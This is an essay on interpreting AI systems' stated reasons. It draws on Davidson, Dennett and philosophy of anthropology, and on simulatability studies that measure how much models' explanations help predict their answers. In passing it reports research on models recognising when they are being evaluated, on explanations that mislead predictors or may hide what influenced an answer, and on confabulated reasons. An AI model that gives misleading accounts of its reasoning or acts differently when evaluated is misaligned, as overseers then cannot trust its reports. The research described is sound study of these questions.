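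Applying charity in Ana's case means first looking for a meaning of "deadline" that makes the system's sentence true. If the university has a day-before rule, that rule could supply the meaning. But if the system told another student who wrote at 11 p.m. on the last day that he was "in good time", that meaning doesn't fit, and a mistake about the time becomes the better explanation.

A reading can also fit every decision so far and still be wrong. Davidson wanted a theory of a language to state when each sentence of the language is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* considers a theory of German on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Snow is white and grass is green, so this theory correctly counts the sentence as true. But it doesn't fit the way speakers point at snow and call it "Schnee", and it would give the wrong answer if snow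 were another colour. Similarly, if no late student has ever had a good excuse, the system's past decisions can't show whether excuses matter, so we have to ask about a student like Ben.

Sometimes several interpretations fit everything a speaker does or would do. Davidson held that there is then no further fact about which is correct, which follows from his view that beliefs are whatever a good interpretation ascribes. Ellis objects that Davidson reaches that view only by assuming from the start that minds are open to interpretation, and finds no independent support for this assumption in Davidson's work. We can use charity to work out what a text implies without accepting Davidson's account of what beliefs are.

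### Whether norms of rationality rule out forecasts

Davidson also used charity to argue, in *Mental Events* (1970), that no strict laws connect reasons with behaviour. He called this thesis the anomalism of the mental. When we ascribe a belief to someone, we ask how well it fits with everything else they think and do, and we may withdraw the ascription if the belief fits badly. But we don't revise a physical measurement, such as a reading of electrical activity in the brain, just because it would imply that the person is inconsistent.

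If a strict law linked a certain brain state to the belief that a deadline has passed, a scan could establish whether you had the belief, even if everything you said and did suggested otherwise. Davidson thought that a state ascribed so mechanically would no longer be a belief, because whether you had it would not depend on considerations of rationality. Brain states might still happen to occur in rational patterns, so that the scan results always matched an interpreter's judgements. On Davidson's view, we could never treat that correlation as a strict law, because we would have to be ready to give it up whenever the rest of the person's behaviour conflicted with it.

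The argument excludes some statistical laws but not others. In *Thinking Causes* (1993), Davidson explained that a strict law has no caveats or "other things being equal" clauses, and is as deterministic as nature allows. A law that gives the exact chance that an atom will decay could be strict. So his argument, if it works, excludes a law that gives an exact and exceptionless chance that someone with a certain belief will act in a certain way. It allows rough generalisations, including probabilistic ones, which *Mental Events* accepts as part of our everyday knowledge of people. One example would be "When this system cites lateness, it refuses the next late request about nine times in ten". This might stop being true when the developer updates the model, but it can still be useful for forecasting until then.

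Davidson's argument therefore doesn't count against the predictive reading of the reduction claim, as language models show. If we fix a model's weights, its settings and the text so far, arithmetic determines the probability of every possible next token. That is about as strict as a law could be, but it is a law about numbers and tokens, not about lateness or unfairness. Thousands of different strings of tokens would give Ana the same reason, and the arithmetic does not group them together.

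The interpretive reading is harder to assess. Ellis reports Davidson's view that an interpreter who knew all of a speaker's potential behaviour and its circumstances could know everything the speaker believes. This view favours the reduction claim in making belief a matter of public behaviour, but the interpreter can only infer beliefs from behaviour by applying charity, a standard of good reasoning that isn't part of the behavioural record. Behaviour could therefore determine what a reason means even though we can't learn the meaning from a prediction of that behaviour alone.

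### Interpretation as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett rejected the contrast between interpreting and predicting. His intentional stance is a method of prediction in which you treat an object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Most people would predict a chess computer's moves this way. They know nothing about its program, but they expect it to save its queen. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* similarly says that talk about mental states in general simplifies complicated underlying processes and allows us to predict behaviour.

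Does the intentional stance find anything that a statistical model would miss? In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. Take 10,000 decisions by the essay system, half of them refusals, and suppose that we already have the students' requests. Listing the decisions takes 10,000 bits. If the principle "refuse late requests unless there is a good excuse" gets 90% of them right, we can store the principle together with a coded list of its mistakes, which takes about

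10,000 × (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 4,690 bits.

The principle is a real pattern if we can write it in fewer than about 5,300 bits, or roughly 660 characters of plain text. A principle that got half the decisions right would not save any bits.

By this standard, the principle looks like a statistical model written in English, and a defender of the reduction claim could accept it as such. A rival principle could also get 90% right while making different mistakes. Dennett accepted that there might then be no fact about which of the two an agent followed.

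But he also thought someone could predict everything and still miss a real pattern. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined Martians who can predict all human movements from physics. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. Her husband says he is coming home early with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an enormous calculation, and can't see how the Earthling did it with so little information.

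The Martian can predict every movement. If the husband had taken a taxi, or Mrs Gardner had used other words, another calculation would have given the right result. But the Martian doesn't see that all these sequences of movements amount to the same thing, a man bringing wine home because his wife asked him to. On Dennett's view, then, the only thing that doesn't reduce to prediction is a way of grouping behaviour by what it means. That grouping matters a great deal to a student who has one refusal and no means of collecting 10,000 more.

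Anyone who takes the intentional stance has to work out what the agent ought to do, so her predictions depend on what its outputs mean. A statistical model of the outputs doesn't depend on their meaning. If her predictions are good, they show that interpretation can work, but a forecaster with enough data might do as well without it.

### How much to ascribe to a language model

None of this requires us to decide whether the essay system has beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that we speak of quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and if this interpretation makes sense of what it does and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Some philosophers offer this as a theory of belief, whereas Chalmers stipulates it as the meaning of a new word, as Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra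 Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Congdon's example is that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare. We can likewise say that the essay system quasi-believes that Ana was late, and test that claim.

A system must still meet certain conditions to fit the definition. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the view that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. On this view, a model's outputs must be stable enough for us to explain them as promoting goals. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

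They are more confident that language models have internal representations. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. A second program, given only the model's internal activity, learned to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This doesn't settle the question about goals, because the essay system could accurately represent when every request arrived and still have no stable policy on lateness.

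In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that words like "belief" imply too much about language models. We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, but that wouldn't describe what happens inside it. These words come from the study of creatures with brains, and philosophers disagree about what they mean even for those creatures. DeVita considers quasi-beliefs an improvement, but thinks the resulting explanations are psychological in name only and that anyone content with them might overlook whatever unusual states a language model does have.

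DeVita instead draws what he calls a cognitive graph, which shows a query, the information the system uses, and its output. If the output is a single correct answer, the system is in a K-state, which resembles knowledge. A B-state, which resembles belief, adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For example, a model asked about the colour of the sky might return several shades of blue, each with its own probability. In a D-state, the counterpart of desire, the system ranks the possible answers relative to a goal.

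DeVita's warning is useful, but before we can draw one of his graphs for Ana's refusal, we still have to interpret the system's sentence and decide which claim it makes. "The deadline" is as ambiguous in a graph as it was in the email. A pocket almanac that gave the right answer would also seem to be in a K-state, so it isn't clear that the new labels describe a system any more closely than "quasi-knowledge" does. DeVita allows that the two approaches may turn out to agree.

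Other writers disagree about how cautious to be in ascribing mental states to AI systems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary habit of ascribing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some grounds for thinking they have them, though further evidence could defeat those grounds. It recommends more caution about consciousness. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers who study scheming in AI systems often use mental language that their findings don't support. In one study, models could identify better than chance whether a transcript came from an evaluation, and the researchers concluded that models "often know when they are being evaluated". But a model that can classify a transcript when asked might never consider, unprompted, whether it is being evaluated.

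A more radical doubt is whether the system's sentence means anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that it doesn't, because language models can't have the intentions that meaning requires. The paper accepts that people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. DeVita replies that the words can get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. We don't need to settle this to interpret the refusal Ana received. The university sent it to her as a decision in English, so she is entitled to ask what it implies when read as English.

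### When to stop assuming that the system is rational

Charity needs a limit, or we could excuse any behaviour, as Hempel saw in the case of Henry's slippers. Anthropologists have argued about where that limit lies, and much of their argument concerned the Azande of central Africa, whom E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

Some of the reasons the Azande gave Evans-Pritchard were easy to follow. He asked a healer who was treating a boy why he had chewed some of the bark and grass himself. The healer said that if the boy died, nobody could accuse him of having given bad medicine. He also said that he had asked the bark to make him belch if the boy was going to recover, and that he had belched. Any doctor who worries about lawsuits will understand the first reason. The second makes sense too, if we grant his belief that bark can answer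 questions.

A harder case was the inheritance of witchcraft. The Azande believed that witchcraft was a substance in the body, that sons inherited it from their fathers, and that an examination after death could reveal it. The men of a clan were related through the male line, so proof that one of them was a witch should have implied that they all were. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Azande understood this argument but didn't accept its conclusion, and in practice regarded only a witch's close paternal relatives as witches. He thought they didn't feel the contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and their dealings with witchcraft never made them confront it.

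Peter Winch replied in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) that the misunderstanding was Evans-Pritchard's. Winch argued that the Azande did not use their ideas about witchcraft as a scientific theory, so anyone who pressed those ideas to a contradiction was using them for a purpose the Azande did not. Robin Horton disagreed, arguing in 1967 that traditional African beliefs about spirits and witches are meant to explain and predict events, much as scientific theories are. Martin Hollis argued that an anthropologist can't begin to translate a language without assuming that its speakers share some everyday beliefs and basic rules of reasoning with her. This is close to Davidson's charity, and it implies that we can understand another people only if their standards of reasoning are not too different from ours.

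Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, connect such disputes with language models, which can be very impressive yet behave in apparently irrational ways. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches social scientists developed for strange behaviour in other cultures are useful here too, and that they help us see when behaviour can properly be regarded as irrational and is better explained in non-rational terms.

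The Azande case suggests one way to draw that line. Their beliefs looked inconsistent, but their practice was stable, and everyone knew whom to suspect. When beliefs look inconsistent but practice is stable, the interpreter has probably misread the rule. Suppose the essay system's stated rule is to treat all late requests alike, but it regularly excuses students who have been in hospital. "Late" probably means "late without a good excuse", and we should revise our reading. But suppose it refuses Ben's request, then grants it when he swaps two sentences in his email. Neither the order of his sentences nor anything that depends on it could count for or against giving him more time.

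We could still invent a principle about the order of sentences and add exceptions whenever it failed. But by Dennett's standard, the principle no longer captures a pattern once stating it with its exceptions takes as much space as listing the decisions themselves. If a shorter, non-rational explanation predicts the reversals, such as a quirk in how the model weighs the last sentence of an email, it is the better explanation. The stated reason would still mean what it meant before, but we would have no grounds for thinking that the system decides by it.

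We can reject one of a system's stated reasons without dismissing the whole system. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that we should expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious, and that such failures don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. Excellent performance on one kind of task also doesn't justify assuming competence at others. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, their thinking is probably associative and doesn't involve reasoning. If that's right, non-rational explanations will be much more common. We can still use charity to work out what a model's text implies, but it will be a poor guide to why the model produced it.

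### Whose reason it is

Charity also assumes a single speaker. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who did this would be cheating, but the chatbot had never settled on an object. Similarly, if the essay system generated its explanation to Ana ten times, it might cite lateness in six replies and missing evidence in four. It would be misleading to call either the system's reason without mentioning the other.

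Instructions can also change the character a model speaks as. One university department might tell the model to act as a strict registrar, and another as a supportive tutor. If the registrar calls lateness decisive and the tutor calls it unimportant, the model hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, any more than a barrister does when she argues opposite sides for different clients. Training can also shift a model's character in ways nobody asked for. In *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, Wilder describes evidence that when developers train a model to behave in a certain way, it may adopt a persona that would explain the behaviour, along with other traits that fit the persona. Models switch between these groups of traits in a way that people don't, although the groups themselves resemble those found in people.

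*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. We would then read "the registrar refused because Ana was late" much as we read a statement about a character in a novel. We can still work out what the registrar's principle implies, just as we can with what Sherlock Holmes ought to conclude from a muddy boot. But Ana's essay and the university that adopted the registrar's decision are real.

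So before an interpreter looks for contradictions, she should establish which version of the model wrote the reason, under what instructions, and what came earlier in the conversation. She can then repeat the question under the same conditions to see whether the reason is stable, and afterwards change the conditions one at a time. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends severe tests of behaviour across many contexts, because it argues that attempts to match a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile by themselves. If the essay system treats lateness the same way as registrar and as tutor, we can ascribe the principle to the model. If it applies the principle only when its instructions tell it to be firm about deadlines, the principle belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, and Ana should complain to them.

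## Measuring how much a stated reason improves prediction

Once we know which answers a stated reason implies, we can check whether the system gives them. Someone who has read the system's reason for refusing Ana should be able to predict its answer to Ben better than someone who knows only that it refused her. Researchers measure this as simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict a system's outputs.

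On the predictive reading of the reduction claim, reading the refusal should make no difference. In the simplest case, the record *H* in the earlier equation is just one original question, *x*₀, and the system's answer to it, *y*₀. The new question *x* is a counterfactual question, which differs from the original in a few known respects. The claim is then that

P(*y* | *x*, *x*₀, *y*₀, *r*) = P(*y* | *x*, *x*₀, *y*₀).

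### How the test works

Mayne and colleagues asked models, among other tasks, to decide whether a patient has heart disease. A typical patient is a man in his forties with chest pain, a flat segment on his electrocardiogram, and normal cholesterol and blood pressure. The model gives an answer and explains it.

The tester now needs a counterfactual question, such as one about the same man in his sixties. If the new question is too far from the old one, the predictor has to guess at things the reason didn't cover. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the example of a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would mostly test whether the predictor knows what the model believes about dollar bills. Changing features mechanically can also produce impossible cases. One such method took a breast cancer patient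 in her sixties who had reached menopause at 40 or later and changed her age to her thirties, but left her age at menopause the same. Mayne and colleagues avoided this in six of their seven tasks by pairing existing dataset records that differed in at most two features.

A predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual question, and guesses how the system will answer. It then guesses again with the stated reason in front of it. Finally, the tester puts the counterfactual question to the system and marks both guesses. Over many questions this gives two accuracies, and the simulatability gain is the difference between them:

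gain = Acc(with reason) − Acc(without reason).

A predictor who is already right nine times in ten has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = [Acc(with reason) − Acc(without reason)] / [1 − Acc(without reason)].

Suppose the reasons raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The gain is 0.06, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The predictor now gets 14 of every 100 guesses wrong instead of 20, which is 30% fewer errors. This is a net figure, since the reasons might have corrected ten guesses and spoiled four. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 0.50 would give an NSG of only 0.12. An NSG of 1 means that the predictor makes no mistakes once it has the reasons, and a negative NSG means that it makes more mistakes with them than without. When the starting accuracy is very high, small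 changes in accuracy produce large changes in NSG. At 0.98, one more correct guess in a hundred gives an NSG of 0.50.

Most of these methods come from earlier work. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote about judging explanations by simulation. Peter Hase and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy with and without the explanation, and tried to correct for leakage, which happens when an explanation gives away the answer the predictor has to guess. Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual questions to language models, but measured accuracy only with the explanation, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped or the questions were easy without them.

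### What the explanations of 18 models added

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 for each of seven tasks. In six tasks, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000 and whether a bank customer would accept an offer. In the seventh, they chose between deaths in the driving dilemmas. Five language models were the predictors. They ran these experiments in January 2026, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

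For every one of the 18 models, explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy. The gain ran from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%. Here are six of the models, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
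| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The last column gives the rate of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after seeing them. The driving dilemma that GPT-5.2 answered both ways is one example. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and about 7% for the strongest models. "Misleading" is perhaps too strong a word, because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed right without the explanation. In some of these cases, every predictor may have guessed wrong anyway.

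Bigger models don't reliably give more predictive reasons. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with each increase in model size, but the small Gemma 3 4B scored highest of all 18 models, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

The subject of the questions mattered more, with the NSG averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas across all the models. Every Gemma 3 model had a negative score on those dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means the predictors made nearly a third more errors after reading its explanations than before. When Mayne and colleagues tested two models on questions about social stereotypes, the scores were again low, at 9.4% and 2.9%. A model's explanation of why it thinks a patient is diabetic therefore deserves more trust as a guide to its next answer than its explanation of a choice in a driving dilemma.

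Mayne and colleagues tested whether models hide the influence of features such as race or sex by comparing how often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed and when it didn't. For race, sex and age in the income task, the ratio of the two rates was about 1. For radiation therapy in the breast cancer task it was 1.83, which suggests that the models had more trouble explaining the influence of technical features than acknowledging that of social ones. These ratios are averages, so they don't rule out a misleading explanation in an individual case, such as that of the woman whose predicted income fell when the researchers changed her race and marital status.

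A model's reported confidence is a clue to how much its stated reason will improve prediction. Explanations added 11.9 points of prediction accuracy when the model labelled its confidence high, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Oddly, the labels did not indicate whether the models' answers were correct.

No explanation can get a predictor to 100% accuracy if the system answers partly at random. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B many times on each counterfactual question and calculated that a predictor that always guessed the model's most likely answer would have an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% they measured. Given the baseline in the table, 77.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 93.6%. The predictors still made about 19 errors in every 100 guesses after reading the explanations, and randomness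 accounts for about six of these. The rest come from explanations that were wrong or incomplete, or from predictors that made poor use of them.

The test is also unfair to a model that explains its choice as random, as GPT-5.2 once did. If the choice was arbitrary, the explanation was faithful, but it doesn't help a predictor guess the next answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling theSystem repeatedly, so that a predictor could get credit for forecasting an even split.

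### How far the gain depends on the predictor

The gain can be positive even if the equation at the start of this section holds, because the equation is about someone who already makes perfect use of the questions and the earlier answer, and real predictors fall short of that. A stated reason might help them by pointing out something that was already in the question. Similarly, a chess commentator's remark that White is threatening mate adds nothing to the position on the board, but it will help a novice guess Black's next move.

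If that were part of what was going on, better predictors should benefit less, and they do. As a predictor, Qwen 3 32B went from 65.0% to 76.9% when it saw explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini had less room to improve, but that isn't the whole story, because even the share of errors removed was smaller, at about 23% against 34%. (The comparison is a little rough, since Gemini 3 Flash predicted a smaller sample.)

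Mayne and colleagues also found that a predictor shown two slightly different questions tends to assume that the difference changes the answer, and that explanations partly correct this bias. When the system had given the same answer to both questions, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without the explanation and 20.4% with it. If the answers stayed the same in about two thirds of all pairs, this improvement alone would account for Qwen's entire gain.

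A stated reason can legitimately lead a reader to expect the same answer. If a model's stated reason is an employee's short time at the company, this implies that the length of her commute matters less, so a reader who expects no change when only the commute changes has understood the reason correctly. But a paragraph that firmly defended the original answer might also make a predictor expect no change, whatever considerations it cited. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer improved prediction nearly as much as the system's own, so much of the gain has little to do with the particular system.

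The gain also depends on how many of the system's earlier answers the predictors see. In a variation on the experiment, the predictors that had no explanation didn't see the system's earlier answer either. The gain was then largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had previously shown the smallest. That model gives almost the same answer to everything, so a predictor gets most of the information it needs from one answer, with or without a reason.

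### What people gain

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers predict the answers of GPT-4, which was presented to them as a "robot". The volunteers read a yes-or-no general-knowledge question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question, then guessed how the robot would answer the follow-up. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a line about how they had decided. They went through the questions first without the robot's explanations and then with them.

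After people read GPT-4's reasons, their accuracy at predicting it rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct guesses out of 700, or an NSG of about 5%, and it could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth describe the change in accuracy as a modest improvement, but the change in confidence looks more important, because people felt they understood GPT-4 much better when they were hardly any better at predicting it.

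Language models acting as predictors gained much more than people did from the same kind of explanation. The weaker of two models gained around 30 points on average and the stronger around 15. On questions that people also answered, a model's guess matched the human one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So we shouldn't assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured with models as predictors would hold for people. GPT-4 is an old model, and explanations from newer models may help people more, but that needs testing on people.

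The volunteers' notes show that they did best when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the follow-up. One had read about the National School Lunch Program, which gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred which pupils GPT-4 would think are guaranteed a lunch. GPT-4 had also argued that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and another volunteer was stuck because the follow-up changed one condition and the explanation didn't make clear which were essential. In other cases, a vivid detail led volunteers away from a correct first guess. One noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

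The Boeing explanation has the same weakness as the refusal Ana received. Both give a consideration without indicating what would outweigh it. Anyone who can question the system further should ask which different facts would have changed its answer.

### Stated reasons against measured influences

An observer can also find out what an answer depended on without asking the system, by altering one part of the input at a time and measuring how much the output changes. The resulting scores are called feature attributions. They come entirely from inputs and outputs, so if the reduction claim is right, scores of this kind should make stated reasons unnecessary.

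*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which came after the study with volunteers, directly compared attributions with explanations the models wrote themselves. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini received either a model's own explanation or an attribution turned into a plain statement, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". It then had to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

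| What the predictor saw | Gain in exact predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The second and third rows support the reductionist view. Measuring which sentence an answer depended on improves prediction more than reading the explanation the model wrote after answering. When another model rewrote these attributions as smoother prose, most of the gain disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

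The chain of thought improved predictions the most, but mainly because it contained information about the passage. One question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, although the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the chain of thought, which pointed out the mismatch, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. A more careful predictor would have spotted the mismatch without the chain of thought.

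Hong and Roth used one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved prediction of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from helping the predictor with the task. The rest may be specific to Llama 3.

These rankings of explanations don't carry over from one task to another. With Qwen 3 models and yes-or-no tasks, Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations written for users gave better predictions than the full chain of thought. In the study with general knowledge questions, predictions from the two were about equally good. This may be because a long chain of thought about a patient discusses every symptom, while one about a passage quotes the relevant line.

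The same study also offers evidence on whether reasons still help someone who has a longer record of a model's answers. The researchers trained a small "student" model to imitate each of the three models. One version learned from the model's answers alone and another from its answers and explanations. Both then predicted answers to new questions without seeing any explanation. Only training on chains of thought consistently improved the student's predictions. This is evidence that some stated reasons add useful information to a record of answers, though here too the student may have learned a better way to read passages rather than anything specific to the model it was copying.

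### Predictors that ignore the reason, and reasons that give the game away

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two ways a simulatability score can mislead when the predictor is a language model. They studied text classifiers on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or guessing someone's profession from a short biography. The explanations came from attribution methods, an analysis of the classifiers' internal states and a separate language model, so the classifiers were not explaining themselves. The predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering.

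The first problem is that a predictor can ignore the explanation and classify the texts itself. The researchers chose test items so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. A predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet predictors that had seen only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no information about this classifier, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a predictor that matches all of the classifier's correct answers must also match 40% of its mistakes, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the predictors and the classifier found the same texts difficult.

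Adding explanations then changed little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method characterised the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Telling the predictors to imitate a classifier even where they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

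Hiding the class names, so that the predictor has to say "Class 0" instead of "surgeon", stops it from relying on what it knows about surgeons, but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates the second problem. They tested an explanation that consisted only of the class name, which revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon". It beat every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained no information about how the classifier decides.

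Task-solving should distort the results for the 18 models less, because it helps the predictor equally with and without the explanation, so the subtraction removes it. If anything, it hides some of what a reason contributes. Solving the task would also not have been enough to predict the models' answers, because the models were often wrong. None averaged above 68% on the six tasks with a correct answer. The predictors saw the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation could not improve prediction by revealing it. But an explanation could still make the next question easier to answer, for example by mentioning what executives typically earned in 1994. Subtraction doesn't remove this kind of help, because the predictor gets it only when the explanation is shown.

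Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the system's mistakes in the test, choosing tasks that the predictor can't easily solve, using several predictors, and always comparing real explanations with one that merely leaks the label. Anyone who cites an NSG to defend a system's explanations should be able to say how the test handled each of these points.

### Whether a predictor has to understand the reason

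The gains refute the view that stated reasons are noise unconnected to what the system does. Text unrelated to the system or its task would not have improved predictions for all 18 models. A reductionist who claims only that reasons are more data can readily accept this.

NSG also measures a reason by the reductionist's own standard, prediction, so a statement can score perfectly without giving any reason at all. Suppose the essay system had ended its refusal to Ana with a list of what it would tell every other student (no to Ben, yes to Chloe, and so on). If the list was accurate, a predictor could copy it and achieve an NSG of 1. But Ana would have learned nothing about why she was refused, and could dispute only the forecasts.

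A defender of the interpretive view can reply that this overlooks how the predictor uses an ordinary reason. "The request came after the deadline" doesn't mention Ben, so to make a forecast about him from it, a predictor has to understand what a deadline is, see that Ben missed it too and consider whether a week in hospital makes a difference. Mayne and colleagues instructed the predictors to do exactly this. On this view, the accuracy score depends on the predictor's interpretation and can't replace it.

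The volunteers' notes support this as a description of what people do when a reason helps them, but it is less convincing for models. Some predictors solve the task themselves, so they can forecast correctly without using the reason. A predictor that merely becomes less inclined to expect a change may not have followed the argument either. Editing the reason could test whether a predictor follows it. If we replace "after the deadline" with "without a medical certificate", a predictor that follows the content should change its forecast for a student who was on time but had no certificate, and keep its forecasts for students the edit doesn't affect. A predictor that expects a change less often whenever it sees an explanation would treat both groups the same way.

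Suppose a model passes that test. The reductionist can still fall back on the rejoinder that the predictor is itself a statistical model.

That may be true, but the reduction claim concerned a statistical model of the system's outputs. The predictors in these experiments had seen only one answer and one explanation from the system, which is far too little to learn that deadlines have anything to do with lateness. They had learned that from a huge amount of text, most of it by people who had never dealt with the system. If the predictor needs a model of how people in general use the word "deadline", then the system's outputs did not contain everything we learned from the reason. The reductionist is relying on outside knowledge of English, which an interpreter would call knowing what the words mean.

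The reductionist's best answer is that outside knowledge is only a shortcut. Given enough of the system's refusals, a forecaster who knew no English could notice that a certain string of letters tends to go with refusing requests that arrive after a certain time. This would work for any reason the system gives often, but not for a new one. Suppose the system refuses a student an extension because he has already had two this term, a reason it has never given before. A forecaster who reads English can guess straight away that the system will be kinder to a student who has had none, while the forecaster who knows no English must wait for more cases.

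An experiment could measure that difference by comparing two predictors. The first would be trained on a record of a system's answers and reasons, with each word of the reasons replaced by an arbitrary code. The second would be trained on the same record in plain English. Both would then be tested on reasons that were not in the record. The second predictor should do much better at first. The reductionist would have to show that the gap closes as the record grows, even though each test uses a new reason.

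## Checking whether the system knows its reasons better than an outsider

A stated reason can help someone predict an AI system's behaviour even if an outsider could have written it. Suppose a clerk at Ana's university reads her request and the refusal, and guesses that the system refused the request because it was late. If the clerk's guess helps Ben predict his own result as well as the system's explanation does, then the system's explanation deserves no more weight than the clerk's guess.

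An AI system's stated reasons would deserve more weight than an outsider's account of them if the system had privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without watching what you do or asking anyone else. It is much less clear that people know the reasons for their choices in this way.

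### What people know about their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often know the reasons for their own behaviour no better than an outsider does. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false account of why one acted.

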